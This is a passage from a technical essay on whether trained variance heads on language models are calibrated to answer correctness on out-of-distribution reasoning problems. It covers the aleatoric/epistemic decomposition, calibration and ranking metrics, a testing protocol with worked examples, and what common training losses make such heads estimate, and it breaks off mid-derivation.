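# Are trained variance heads calibrated to correctness on out-of-distribution reasoning problems?

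## Variance heads, kinds of uncertainty and calibration

A variance head is a small trained part of a neural network that attaches one number to an answer, either a variance or a score that its designers treat as one. They intend a low number to indicate that the answer is safe to rely on. The idea comes from uncertainty quantification, the study of how reliable predictions are, and has spread from numerical forecasts and image recognition to language models that solve problems in logic and mathematics. Variance heads are attractive there because reading a number takes far less work than checking a chain of reasoning.

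*Deliberative Reasoning Network* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle. City A is in a South American country famous for ski resorts and wine. Chile is famous for both and lies entirely west of the Andes. An hour's drive due west from the centre of City A leads to the Andes. The question is which side of the mountains the city is on. It must be on the east side, because the mountains are to its west, but language models can follow the association with Chile and answer "west".

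Suppose a model answers the puzzle and its head gives that answer a variance of 0.02, far below the usual value. A user who does not know the solution might accept the answer because its variance is low. Xu and colleagues built a network that follows a similar rule. It computes a variance for each candidate answer, which they label epistemic uncertainty, and returns the candidate with the lowest. This rule is only as reliable as the link between low variance and correctness, and that link has to hold on puzzles unlike those in the head's training set.

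### What a head reads and what it returns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its layers compute vectors called hidden states, as well as attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The model then assigns each possible next token a probability, called a token probability. A variance head takes some of these values as input.

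How well a head detects errors depends on its inputs. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and trained a small additional network, or head, to spot false claims in the biographies the model wrote. With attention weights and token probabilities as input, the head scored 64.2 out of 100 on a measure of detection. With hidden states alone it scored 58.2, and adding hidden states to the other two inputs lowered the score to 58.9. The researchers attribute this to hidden states carrying a lot of information about the subject matter, which the head overfits to. If they are right, a head that uses hidden states is at particular risk of losing accuracy when the subject changes.

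Variance heads can output quite different quantities, all called "uncertainty". A network that predicts tomorrow's temperature can output a best guess and a variance, which estimates how widely the true values scatter around that guess. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists this as an aleatoric variance head, a term explained below. The network of Xu and colleagues instead represents each candidate answer as a bell-shaped cloud in an abstract space of meanings, and the variance is the width of the cloud. That width is defined without reference to correctness, so any connection between the two has to come from the training loss, the quantity that training minimises.

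Shelmanov and colleagues' head outputs a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means that a claim is probably false. The classifiers in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) likewise read hidden states and estimate whether an answer is correct. Heads of this type are correctness heads. They learn from labels of right and wrong, and their output is at least meant as a probability.

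### Two kinds of uncertainty and the law that adds them up

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which relevant data could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, and her remaining uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If instead her best estimate is 20% but she has too little data to trust it, her doubt about that estimate is epistemic.

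A common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train an ensemble, several models on the same task, and see how much they disagree. The software library *probly* (2026), for instance, trains ten copies of a model from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. The law of total variance then splits the uncertainty in two. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits its use for this purpose to Depeweg and colleagues, who published it in 2018:

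Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

Here Y is the outcome and θ are the parameters of one ensemble member. The first term on the right, labeled "aleatoric", is the variance that each member predicts for the outcome, averaged over the members. The second term, labeled "epistemic", is the variance of the members' mean predictions.

Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the probability of a correct answer is p, Y has variance p(1 − p). *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) uses the law of total variance in this form for language models. Suppose three ensemble members put the chance of a correct answer at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The members' own variances are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.13. Their predictions differ from the average by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4,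 and the mean of the squared differences is 0.08. The two parts add up to the total, 0.13 + 0.08 = 0.21.

| Members' chances of a correct answer | Average chance | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

If three ensemble members each give an answer a 0.1 probability of being correct, the epistemic variance is zero because they all give the same probability. But the ensemble estimates that the answer is wrong nine times in ten. A user who prefers low epistemic variance would choose it over an answer with higher variance and a 70% chance of being right. Using total variance does not help, since p(1 − p) is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9. Even an accurate estimate of the variance does not measure the chance that an answer is correct.

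The intuition partly holds when a question has two options and the model always returns the one it rates as more probable. In that case p cannot fall below 0.5, so a smaller total variance means a higher p. Epistemic variance still doesn't indicate how high p is, because it is also zero when every ensemble member gives the returned answer a probability of 0.55. Moreover, p is only the model's own estimate, so every kind of variance can be low on a wrong answer. For example, if every member has learned to associate Chile with the western side, all of them may give "west" a probability of 0.95 on a question where "west" is wrong.

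Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why variance became a measure of uncertainty. They define uncertainty as the loss one expects from a decision after making the best available choice. If the decision is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, that expected loss is the variance. But our user has to accept or reject an answer. If she cares only whether it is right, the same definition gives a different measure, one minus the probability of the most probable answer.

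*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that a single network has zero epistemic uncertainty in the ensemble sense, because it is an ensemble with only one member. So if a head on a single network has an output called "epistemic", that output doesn't measure disagreement between models. It is a learned estimate, and the head's training loss determines what it estimates.

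### Calibration, discrimination and unfamiliar inputs

Calibration to correctness is one of several properties a user may want from an uncertainty score, and a head may have one of them without the others. It means that answers with the same score are correct as often as the score implies, so about 90 in 100 answers scored as "90% likely to be right" should be right. A raw variance, such as 0.02, doesn't give a probability of being correct until someone chooses how to convert it to one.

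Discrimination concerns only ranking. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. If 70% of the answers on a test are correct, a head that outputs 70% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot help anyone choose between answers. A head that outputs 51% for every correct answer and 49% for every incorrect one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated.

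Discrimination can be poor even in distribution. Grünefeld and colleagues tracked uncertainty through the written reasoning of five fairly small language models and trained classifiers to predict from how it changed whether the final answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the model. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems with improbable vocabulary, it reached 0.80 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.52 for Qwen 2.5, where chance is 0.50. They trained a separate classifier for each model and benchmark, so a change of benchmark between training and test cannot explain the weak result.

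Detecting unfamiliar inputs is another separate task. A detector should give a bad score to a problem that looks unlike the training data, however good the answer is. That can be useful, but a model doesn't necessarily get unfamiliar problems wrong. It may easily solve a simple sum in strange notation, while the puzzle about City A uses ordinary sentences about well-known geography and still misleads. Even a perfect novelty detector could therefore pass the wrong answer and flag the right one. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out more generally that uncertainty computed from a model alone doesn't reliably indicate whether to trust it, and that it needs to be compared with outside evidence such as known correct answers.

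### What "out-of-distribution" can mean for a reasoning problem

A problem is in-distribution for a head if it comes from the same source as the head's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The difference is often visible in photographs but less so in reasoning problems, where "OOD" covers changes that may have very different effects.

The mildest shift is new wording. GSM-Symbolic, which Grünefeld and colleagues also use, alters GSM8K problems in controlled ways but keeps their logic intact. Problems can also become harder while their type stays the same. Xu and colleagues trained and tested on 1,000 logic puzzles, then added ten much harder handmade ones. A new task is a bigger shift. Xu and colleagues also applied a network trained only on their puzzles to four public benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to plausible falsehoods,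 and LogiQA, which tests logical reading comprehension.

Deliberately misleading problems, in which a strong association points away from the correct answer, can be in-distribution or out-of-distribution, depending on the head's training data. The City A puzzle is misleading for an ordinary language model, but it is in-distribution for a head trained on hundreds of puzzles with the same kind of trap. Success on it shows that the head has learned this trap, but not how the head would perform on a trap of another design. A claim that a head "works on adversarial problems" therefore means little unless we know which problems the head was trained on.

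Scores from different test sets also need to be compared with care. Shelmanov and colleagues trained their head on biographies, where it scored 0.66 on their measure of detection, and then tested it on seven other topics, such as films and landmarks, where it scored between 0.34 and 0.56. Part of this drop comes from the test sets rather than the head. False claims were rarer in the other topics, so random guessing scored only 0.10 to 0.26 there, compared with 0.29 on the biographies.

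### Is the division between aleatoric and epistemic well defined?

Many researchers doubt it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles and illustrate the conflict with a small example. A model estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, and training has ruled out every value except 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of candidates, since only two remain. If it is defined as distance from the training data, it depends on the input.

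They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods, so in practice the two estimates carry nearly the same information. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the confusion arises because two words are too few to describe a model's uncertainty, how far data would reduce it, how well the model performs and how noisy the data are.

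*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the critique that bears most directly on distribution shift, a proof that uses a hidden coin and two types of input. All training data are type 0, where the labels are random and independent of the coin. For type 1 inputs, the label equals the coin's value. The standard measure classes all the uncertainty about a type 1 label as epistemic, yet no amount of type 0 data reduces it, while a single type 1 label removes it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

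Ensembles miss the latter kind. In a slightly noisy version of the set-up, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.368 throughout. The networks converge because the best forecast without information about the coin is 50%, and good training brings each of them to it. Young adds that such a forecast passes every calibration check, which is true on average over many problems, each with its own coin. In a single problem with a fixed coin and no noise, all type 1 labels would be the same and the 50% forecast would soon look wrong, but seeing this requires collecting the missing data.

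An obvious objection is that by "reducible" most people mean reducible by some data, not specifically by more data of the same kind. Young agrees that they would say this, but answers that their tools don't work that way. For example, a system may respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source.

Some papers support the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), ensemble disagreement tracked the model's errors, while a separately learned measure of ambiguity tracked disagreement among human annotators and was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. This shows that the two estimates can be built to behave differently. The result is compatible with the near-perfect correlations above because this model was designed to produce the estimates from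 separate parts. *JUCAL* (2026) also keeps the division and calibrates the two kinds of uncertainty jointly, though it acknowledges that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

A position in between treats the division as relative. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until one knows the physical state of the coin. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise makes the boundary depend on the chosen class of models. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary a decision about where to stop refining, and adds a third category for doubt about whether the model's concepts fit the problem. This relative view seems the most defensible of the three because it preserves the arithmetic of the law of total variance and gives up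 only the claim that the labels describe the world.

These labels can mislead on logic puzzles. *JUCAL* describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for somebody with perfect knowledge of how the outcome depends on the input. For City A nothing would remain, because the city is east of the Andes. A model may pick its words at random, but the answer it produces is either right or wrong. So when three members all give an answer a 0.1 chance of being correct, the 0.09 that the law counts as aleatoric comes from a lack of knowledge that the members share, not from randomness in the world. A head that estimates only their disagreement leaves it out.

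## How to test whether low variance signals a correct answer

Testing whether a head's low values go with correct answers requires running it on problems with known solutions and counting how often its low-variance answers are correct. The closest precedent is *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* by Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), who studied a question-answering system that could abstain. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and questions from another dataset. In each run they kept two OOD sources separate, giving the developer a small sample of one and using the other only in the final test. A test of a variance head needs the same separation.

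### The protocol

1. Fix the claim. "Low variance means the answer is reliable" is too vague to fail. "Answers with a variance below 0.05 are correct at least 95% of the time" can fail, provided the tester also states which model writes the answers and what counts as correct.
2. Fit a map from variance to probability of correctness, using in-distribution problems that played no part in training the head. Choose the threshold on the same problems.
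3. Freeze the map and the threshold, then check them on fresh in-distribution problems. A threshold that someone picked because it gave 95% on one sample will tend to do a little worse on the next.
4. Apply both, unchanged, to several kinds of OOD problem, such as new wording, harder problems, a new task and misleading problems with a new kind of trap.
5. Report each kind separately, with the number of accepted answers as well as the share that is correct.

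Freezing the map matters because refitting it on labelled OOD problems tests instead whether the head is useful to someone who already has such labels, and a user facing a new kind of problem usually doesn't.

In an invented example, a developer makes the 95% claim above using a map with only two values. It assigns a 95% chance of being correct to answers with a variance below 0.05, which her system accepts, and 50% to the rest, which it rejects. On 1,000 fresh in-distribution problems, the system accepts 400 answers, of which 380 (95%) are correct. Of the 600 it rejects, 300 (50%) are correct. On 1,000 OOD problems, it accepts 300 answers, of which only 210 (70%) are correct. Of the 700 it rejects, 290 are correct, so the model gets 500 of the OOD problems right overall.

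The score is still informative on the OOD problems, since accepted answers are correct more often than rejected ones (70% against 41%). But 70% is far below the claimed 95%. If the tester had pooled the two sets, 590 of 700 accepted answers would have been correct, or 84%, which doesn't match the accuracy on either set. If only one problem in ten were OOD, the pooled figure would be 93% and the failure would be easy to miss.

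A mixed test is still worth running alongside the separate ones, because users ask both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues found that when their model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was correct about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on OOD questions. The model's probabilities ranked answers within a single source about as well as a specially trained classifier did, but they did clearly worse on mixtures because the system abstained too rarely on the unfamiliar questions.

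### What the common metrics measure and miss

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, define calibration as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the stated probability and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The equation must hold at every value of f(X), which is stricter than the developer's claim. Her 400 accepted answers could include some with tiny variance that are correct 99% of the time and others near the threshold that are correct only 80% of the time.

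Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of the gap. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the differences, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is their average stated probability. The example has two natural bins, so its value is zero in distribution and about 0.135 OOD (0.3 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.7 × |0.41 − 0.50|).

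Most maps produce many different probabilities, so ECE depends on how they are binned. If a head is overconfident at one end of a bin and underconfident at the other, the errors cancel and ECE comes out too low. It can also come out too high, because chance variation within the bins gives a positive value even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that researchers typically fit the bin averages on the test data.

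More data doesn't fully solve this. Chatterjee and Barber make an earlier result precise for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. They show that for any estimator and any sample size, the estimator's average is far from the true value on some distribution. Their alternative, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts answers by stated probability, takes the difference between outcome and stated probability for each answer, multiplies it by the same difference for the next answer in the list, and averages the products. The average is positive if the differences for neighbouring answers tend to have the same sign. Its expected value is zero only under perfect calibration and never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

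Plain ECE may still do well in practice. ERR Novaator's *Uus meetod viib närvivõrgu enesekindluse tegeliku täpsusega kooskõlla*, an Estonian report on Markus Kängsepp's doctoral thesis, says ECE gave the best single-number estimate in his comparison. But a tester doesn't need ECE to check a claim about one threshold. She can count how many accepted answers are correct, without choosing bins.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, explains how to split it into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on that overall rate. For the OOD problems the sum is 0.024 − 0.017 + 0.25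 = 0.257. Someone who ignored the head and stated 50% for every answer would score 0.25, which is slightly better. The split shows, as the total alone would not, that the head does separate better answers from worse ones, but that if a user takes its probabilities at face value, miscalibration worsens the score by more than this separation improves it.

The developer's rule accepts 210 of the 500 correct OOD answers (42%) and 90 of the 500 incorrect ones (18%). With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.42 − 0.18)/2 = 0.62. The raw variances could have a higher or lower AUROC, since they also rank answers within the accepted and rejected groups. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of all answers that are correct, so an AUROC of 0.62 is compatible with any accuracy among accepted answers.

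The curve of error against coverage comes closest to what a user experiences. To draw it, the tester moves the threshold from strict to lenient and plots the error rate among accepted answers at each level of coverage. On the OOD problems, the developer's frozen threshold gives 30% coverage and 30% error. The curve may show that a stricter threshold would have given 5% error, but the tester can find that threshold only by looking at the OOD labels. The tester therefore needs to mark the frozen threshold on the curve.

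Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this area gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. It proposes instead averaging the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong, which in the example is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. The operator of a system may care most about that figure, but a user looking at one accepted answer needs the error rate among accepted answers, which is 30%. The new metric substantially changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of the paper's six datasets.

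| Metric | In-distribution | OOD | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct among accepted answers | 95% | 70% | Correct answers that the system rejects |
| ECE | 0 | 0.135 | Ranking, and errors that cancel within a bin |
| Brier score | 0.169 | 0.257 | Whether the cause is miscalibration, weak ranking or harder problems |
| AUROC of the accept/reject rule | 0.75 | 0.62 | Whether the stated probabilities are right |
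| Error at the frozen threshold, with coverage | 5% at 40% | 30% at 30% | Other thresholds, unless the tester plots the whole curve |

Both ECE and the Brier score also change when accuracy changes but confidence doesn't. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a model that states the same confidence for every answer. If it always states 90%, ECE is 0.1 when 80% of its answers are correct and 0.4 when 50% are. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a smaller effect of the same kind, in which the sampling bias of squared ECE shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that raw scores are unfair for comparing models with different accuracy, which is a good reason for caution when comparing heads on different language models. But for a user who relies on a stated confidence of 95%, a drop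 in accuracy without a matching drop in confidence is the failure being tested for.

Their remedy, reweighting one set of answers to match the accuracy of another, can help explain the failure. In distribution, the developer's system accepted 56% of correct answers and 6% of incorrect ones. At those rates, 90% of accepted answers would have been correct on the OOD problems, where half the answers are wrong. The language model's lower accuracy therefore explains only five of the 25 percentage points lost. The other 20 come from the head, which gave low variance to a smaller share of correct answers and three times the share of incorrect ones on the OOD problems as it did in distribution.

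### What recalibration can repair

Platt scaling is a common way to turn a raw score into a probability. For a variance v it uses the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(Av + B))

and chooses A and B to fit a set of labelled answers. If A is positive, p falls steadily as v rises. An answer with variance 0.02 then gets a higher probability than one with variance 0.06, whatever the exact values of A and B. AUROC depends only on such comparisons, so it stays the same, as does the curve of error against coverage.

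With labelled OOD answers, the developer could correct the probabilities in her map from 95% and 50% to 70% and 41%. Her ECE on those answers would fall to zero and her Brier score to 0.233. But her system would still accept the same 90 wrong answers, and its AUROC would still be 0.62. She could try a stricter threshold, but that would help only if the answers with the lowest variance are correct more often than the other accepted answers.

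This result requires a strictly increasing map. Isotonic regression fits a step function, so it can create ties by giving several answers the same probability. Platt scaling reverses the ranking if A is negative, which would mean that low variance goes with wrong answers on those data. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the answer options for one question, as ERR Novaator explains, but with three or more options it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer.

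Improving the ranking requires information beyond the score. Kamath and colleagues built a classifier that used passage length, answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. Trained on examples from SQuAD and one other dataset, it raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56% on mixtures that included a third source.

### How many answers a test needs

If the true error rate among accepted answers were 5%, the probability of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A tester who sees no errors therefore needs 59 accepted answers to claim an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. If she sees one error, she needs 93. If 30% of OOD answers are accepted, as in the example, getting 59 accepted answers takes about 200 problems of each OOD kind.

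Testing 59 accepted answers is a bare minimum. If 2% of a head's accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 59 will contain at least one error about 70% of the time, and the head will fail the zero-error test. A small test set will therefore often fail to confirm a good head, although it can refute a bad one.

The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 25% to 35% for the 90 errors in 300 accepted OOD answers. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between that range and 5%. For the 20 errors in 400 in-distribution answers, the interval runs from about 3% to 8%. The developer can report an estimated accuracy of 95% in distribution, but even there she hasn't shown that the true accuracy is at least 95%.

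These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Thirty answers to each of ten questions provide much less evidence than one answer to each of 300 questions, because answers to the same question tend to share the same mistake. The tester can account for this with a bootstrap, which Lane describes as recomputing a metric on many random resamples of the data. She should resample whole questions rather than individual answers.

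### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee that may seem to make such testing unnecessary. Suppose the developer records the variance that the head gives to the correct answer on each of 999 in-distribution problems, and uses the 950th smallest value as her cut-off. For a new problem, the system returns every candidate answer whose variance is no higher than the cut-off. If the new problem comes from the same distribution and the correct answer is among the candidates, the returned set contains it with a probability of at least 95%.

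The proof uses only the ranks of the variances. The problems are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable, which holds when they are independent draws from one source. The correct answer's variance for the new problem is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 950 with probability 95%. The guarantee holds even for a poor head, since one that assigned variances at random would satisfy it by returning nearly all candidates.

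An OOD problem comes from a different source, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. If correct answers to OOD problems have variances above the cut-off 20% of the time, the set contains the correct answer only 80% of the time, and the developer couldn't detect this from the 999 in-distribution problems. The guarantee also differs from the developer's claim because it is an average over all problems. It doesn't imply that 95% of the sets with a single candidate contain the correct answer.

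### Choosing a candidate and trusting an answer

A system can use a variance to choose among several candidate answers to one question, or to decide whether to trust the answer it has. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, explain the difference with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated and helps a user decide which questions to leave to the model. But it can't help choose among candidates, because all the answers to a question get the same score.

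They found the same conflict in an experiment with nine language models and four sets of reasoning problems. They drew 30 answers per question and used confidence scores to weight a vote among them. To predict how well a score would work, they paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question and counted how often the correct one scored higher. The model's own ratings of its answers as 0 or 1 had the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005, but ranked only 52% of pairs correctly. The probability the model gave to its answer being true had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but ranked 62% correctly. A vote of ten answers weighted by this probability matched an unweighted vote of about 19, compared with only 11 when weighted by the 0-or-1 ratings.

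Variance can also rank candidates correctly within each question but fail when one threshold is applied across questions. Suppose the correct and incorrect candidates have variances of 0.01 and 0.02 for one question, and 0.10 and 0.20 for another. Choosing the lowest variance gives the correct answer both times, but a threshold of 0.05 would accept the first question's wrong candidate and reject the second question's correct one. If all candidates are wrong, choosing the lowest variance still gives a wrong answer.

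A system that uses variance both to choose an answer and to estimate the probability that it is correct needs a test for each use. Choosing the lowest-variance answer among 20 candidates favours answers whose variance is low by chance, so a map from variance to probability fitted to single answers may overstate how often the chosen answer is correct. The developer should fit the map to answers already chosen this way.

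### Controls

Even a head that passes may add nothing to simpler signals. The first signal to compare it with is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Kamath and colleagues ran their model 30 times with different units randomly switched off (dropout) and scored each answer by the variance of its probability across runs. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer only 25% of questions using this score, compared with 48% using the model's ordinary probability and 57% using the mean probability over the same 30 runs. One possible reason is that runs, like the members of an ensemble, can agree on a low probability, which makes the variance low too.

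Agreement among sampled answers is another baseline that takes little compute. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared it with stated confidence and with the model's probability that its answer was true, using 50 questions from each of two hard benchmarks, GPQA (science) and AIME (competition mathematics). On GPQA, agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31, but stated confidence gave the better curve of error against coverage. These differences are uncertain because there were so few questions. On AIME, every signal was weak. A variance head should at least beat these baselines on the same answers.

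A head can appear to detect correct answers when it only detects easy problems. Suppose that the 1,000 OOD problems in the example consist of 300 easy ones, of which the model gets 210 right, and 700 hard ones, of which it gets 290 right. A head that gives low variance to every easy problem and high variance to every hard one would produce the results above, including the AUROC of 0.62, but it could not tell right answers from wrong ones among problems of similar difficulty. The tester can detect this by grouping the problems by difficulty, for example by how often other models solve them, and computing AUROC within each group.

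The length of the reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its answer) needs the same treatment, because models may write more when a problem is hard. Simple lengths can be informative. When Kamath and colleagues removed passage length from their classifier, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 52%. If a baseline that uses only trace length does as well as the head, the head may have learned little beyond trace length.

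Finally, the correctness labels may be wrong. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident errors on TriviaQA, one of their OOD datasets, and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or slightly different text spans. If the same share of the 90 errors in our example were mislabelled, 89% of accepted answers would be correct instead of 70%, still short of 95%. An audit should also cover answers marked correct, because checking only the apparent errors can raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

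### Testing the word "epistemic"

Passing these tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to measure epistemic uncertainty, so that label needs its own test. An epistemic score should, by definition, fall when the developer adds relevant data and retrains. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports that in image models, the epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew and rose on unrelated images, while the aleatoric estimate stayed roughly constant. *JUCAL* reports a similar fall on all six of its datasets for one version of its method and on five of six for another.

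An epistemic score must fall as training data grows, but that fall proves little. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, point out that total uncertainty also falls with more data, so a score that mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would pass the same test. They therefore run two experiments. In the first, they retrain the model on between 1% and 100% of the data. In the second, they keep the amount of data fixed and randomly swap a growing share of the labels, which adds aleatoric uncertainty and should leave an epistemic score nearly unchanged. A method with separate outputs for a mean and a variance failed the second experiment because its epistemic estimate rose with the label noise. *Not Just How Much, But Where* measures this effect as the percentage rise in the epistemic score divided by the percentage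 rise in the aleatoric score, and treats values above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

De Jong and colleagues also dispute that the near-perfect correlations Mucsányi and colleagues found between the two estimates show a failure to separate noise from ignorance. If noise and ignorance occur together in a dataset, valid estimates of them will also correlate. Only an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed can show whether a method separates them.

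For reasoning problems, it is hard to decide which data is "relevant", because more data of the usual kind may not help, as in Young's coin example. A tester interested in puzzles like City A could add solved puzzles with misleading associations to one training run and the same number of ordinary puzzles to another. On unseen misleading puzzles, the score should fall clearly further in the first run, and accuracy should rise as it does. The tester would also have to retrain the language model itself, because if only the head is trained on the new puzzles, the model has learned nothing new and a lower score reflects a change in the head.

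## What each training loss makes the head estimate

Training adjusts a head to lower its average loss over the training examples, so the head estimates whichever output would give the lowest average loss at each input. Real heads only approximate this ideal output. But if the ideal output isn't epistemic uncertainty, longer training won't make the head estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### Gaussian negative log-likelihood

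In 1994 Nix and Weigend trained a network to output both a mean μ and a variance v for a numerical outcome y. The loss for this purpose is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Apart from a constant, it is

loss = (y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log v

A small v makes every miss expensive through the first term, and a large v is expensive through the second.

Suppose that many outcomes occur at the same input. Their true mean is f, and they scatter around it with variance s², the noise. The average of (y − μ)² is then s² + (f − μ)². Call this m. The average loss is m/(2v) + ½ log v, and its slope in v is (v − m)/(2v²). The slope is negative while v is below m and positive once v is above it, so the lowest point is at v = m:

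best v = s² + (f − μ)²

If the noise variance is 1 and the network's mean is off by 2, the average loss is lowest when the head predicts a variance of 1 + 2² = 5. The loss is 1.30 at a predicted variance of 5 and 2.50 at 1, so training pushes the head's estimate above the true noise variance.

Researchers usually interpret v as aleatoric uncertainty because training also adjusts μ. The loss is lowest when μ equals f, which leaves only the noise for v to estimate. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* interprets the variance output this way and estimates epistemic uncertainty separately, with dropout. But this interpretation depends on the mean being right. In the example, 4 of the 5 comes from the network's error, and v would also be 5 if the mean were perfect and the noise variance were 5.

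The predicted variance v can also be too small, because the head learns from the network's errors on its training data. A linear model with 20 coefficients, fitted to 100 observations with noise variance 1, will have an average squared error of about 0.8 on those observations and about 1.2 on new outcomes at the same inputs. If a large network memorises every training outcome, its training errors shrink towards zero, v shrinks with them, and the loss falls without limit because log v has no lower bound. The network's average squared error on new outcomes at the same inputs would still be about 2, half from the noise in those outcomes and half from the noise it memorised. Fitting v to held-out examples avoids this, at least for inputs like the held-out ones.

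### Second-order predictors

A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over probability distributions. For a question with two outcomes, such as whether a coin lands heads, this is a distribution over possible values of the probability of heads. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act like counts of heads and tails. Its mean is a/(a + b), and its variance is mean × (1 − mean)/(a + b + 1). Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300) both have a mean of 0.7, but their variances are 0.019 and 0.0002. The designers intend the larger variance to express greater ignorance about the coin.

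Evidential networks are second-order predictors that output such counts, or "evidence", directly. Their advantage is that one network gives a prediction and its uncertainty in a single pass, whereas an ensemble needs several networks. But the training data contain only outcomes, and nobody can label an example with the right amount of ignorance, so the loss has to produce a sensible spread from those outcomes alone.

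### Averaging the loss or averaging the prediction

Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If a model gives heads a probability q and its loss is the squared error, it loses (1 − q)² on heads and q² on tails. The average is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

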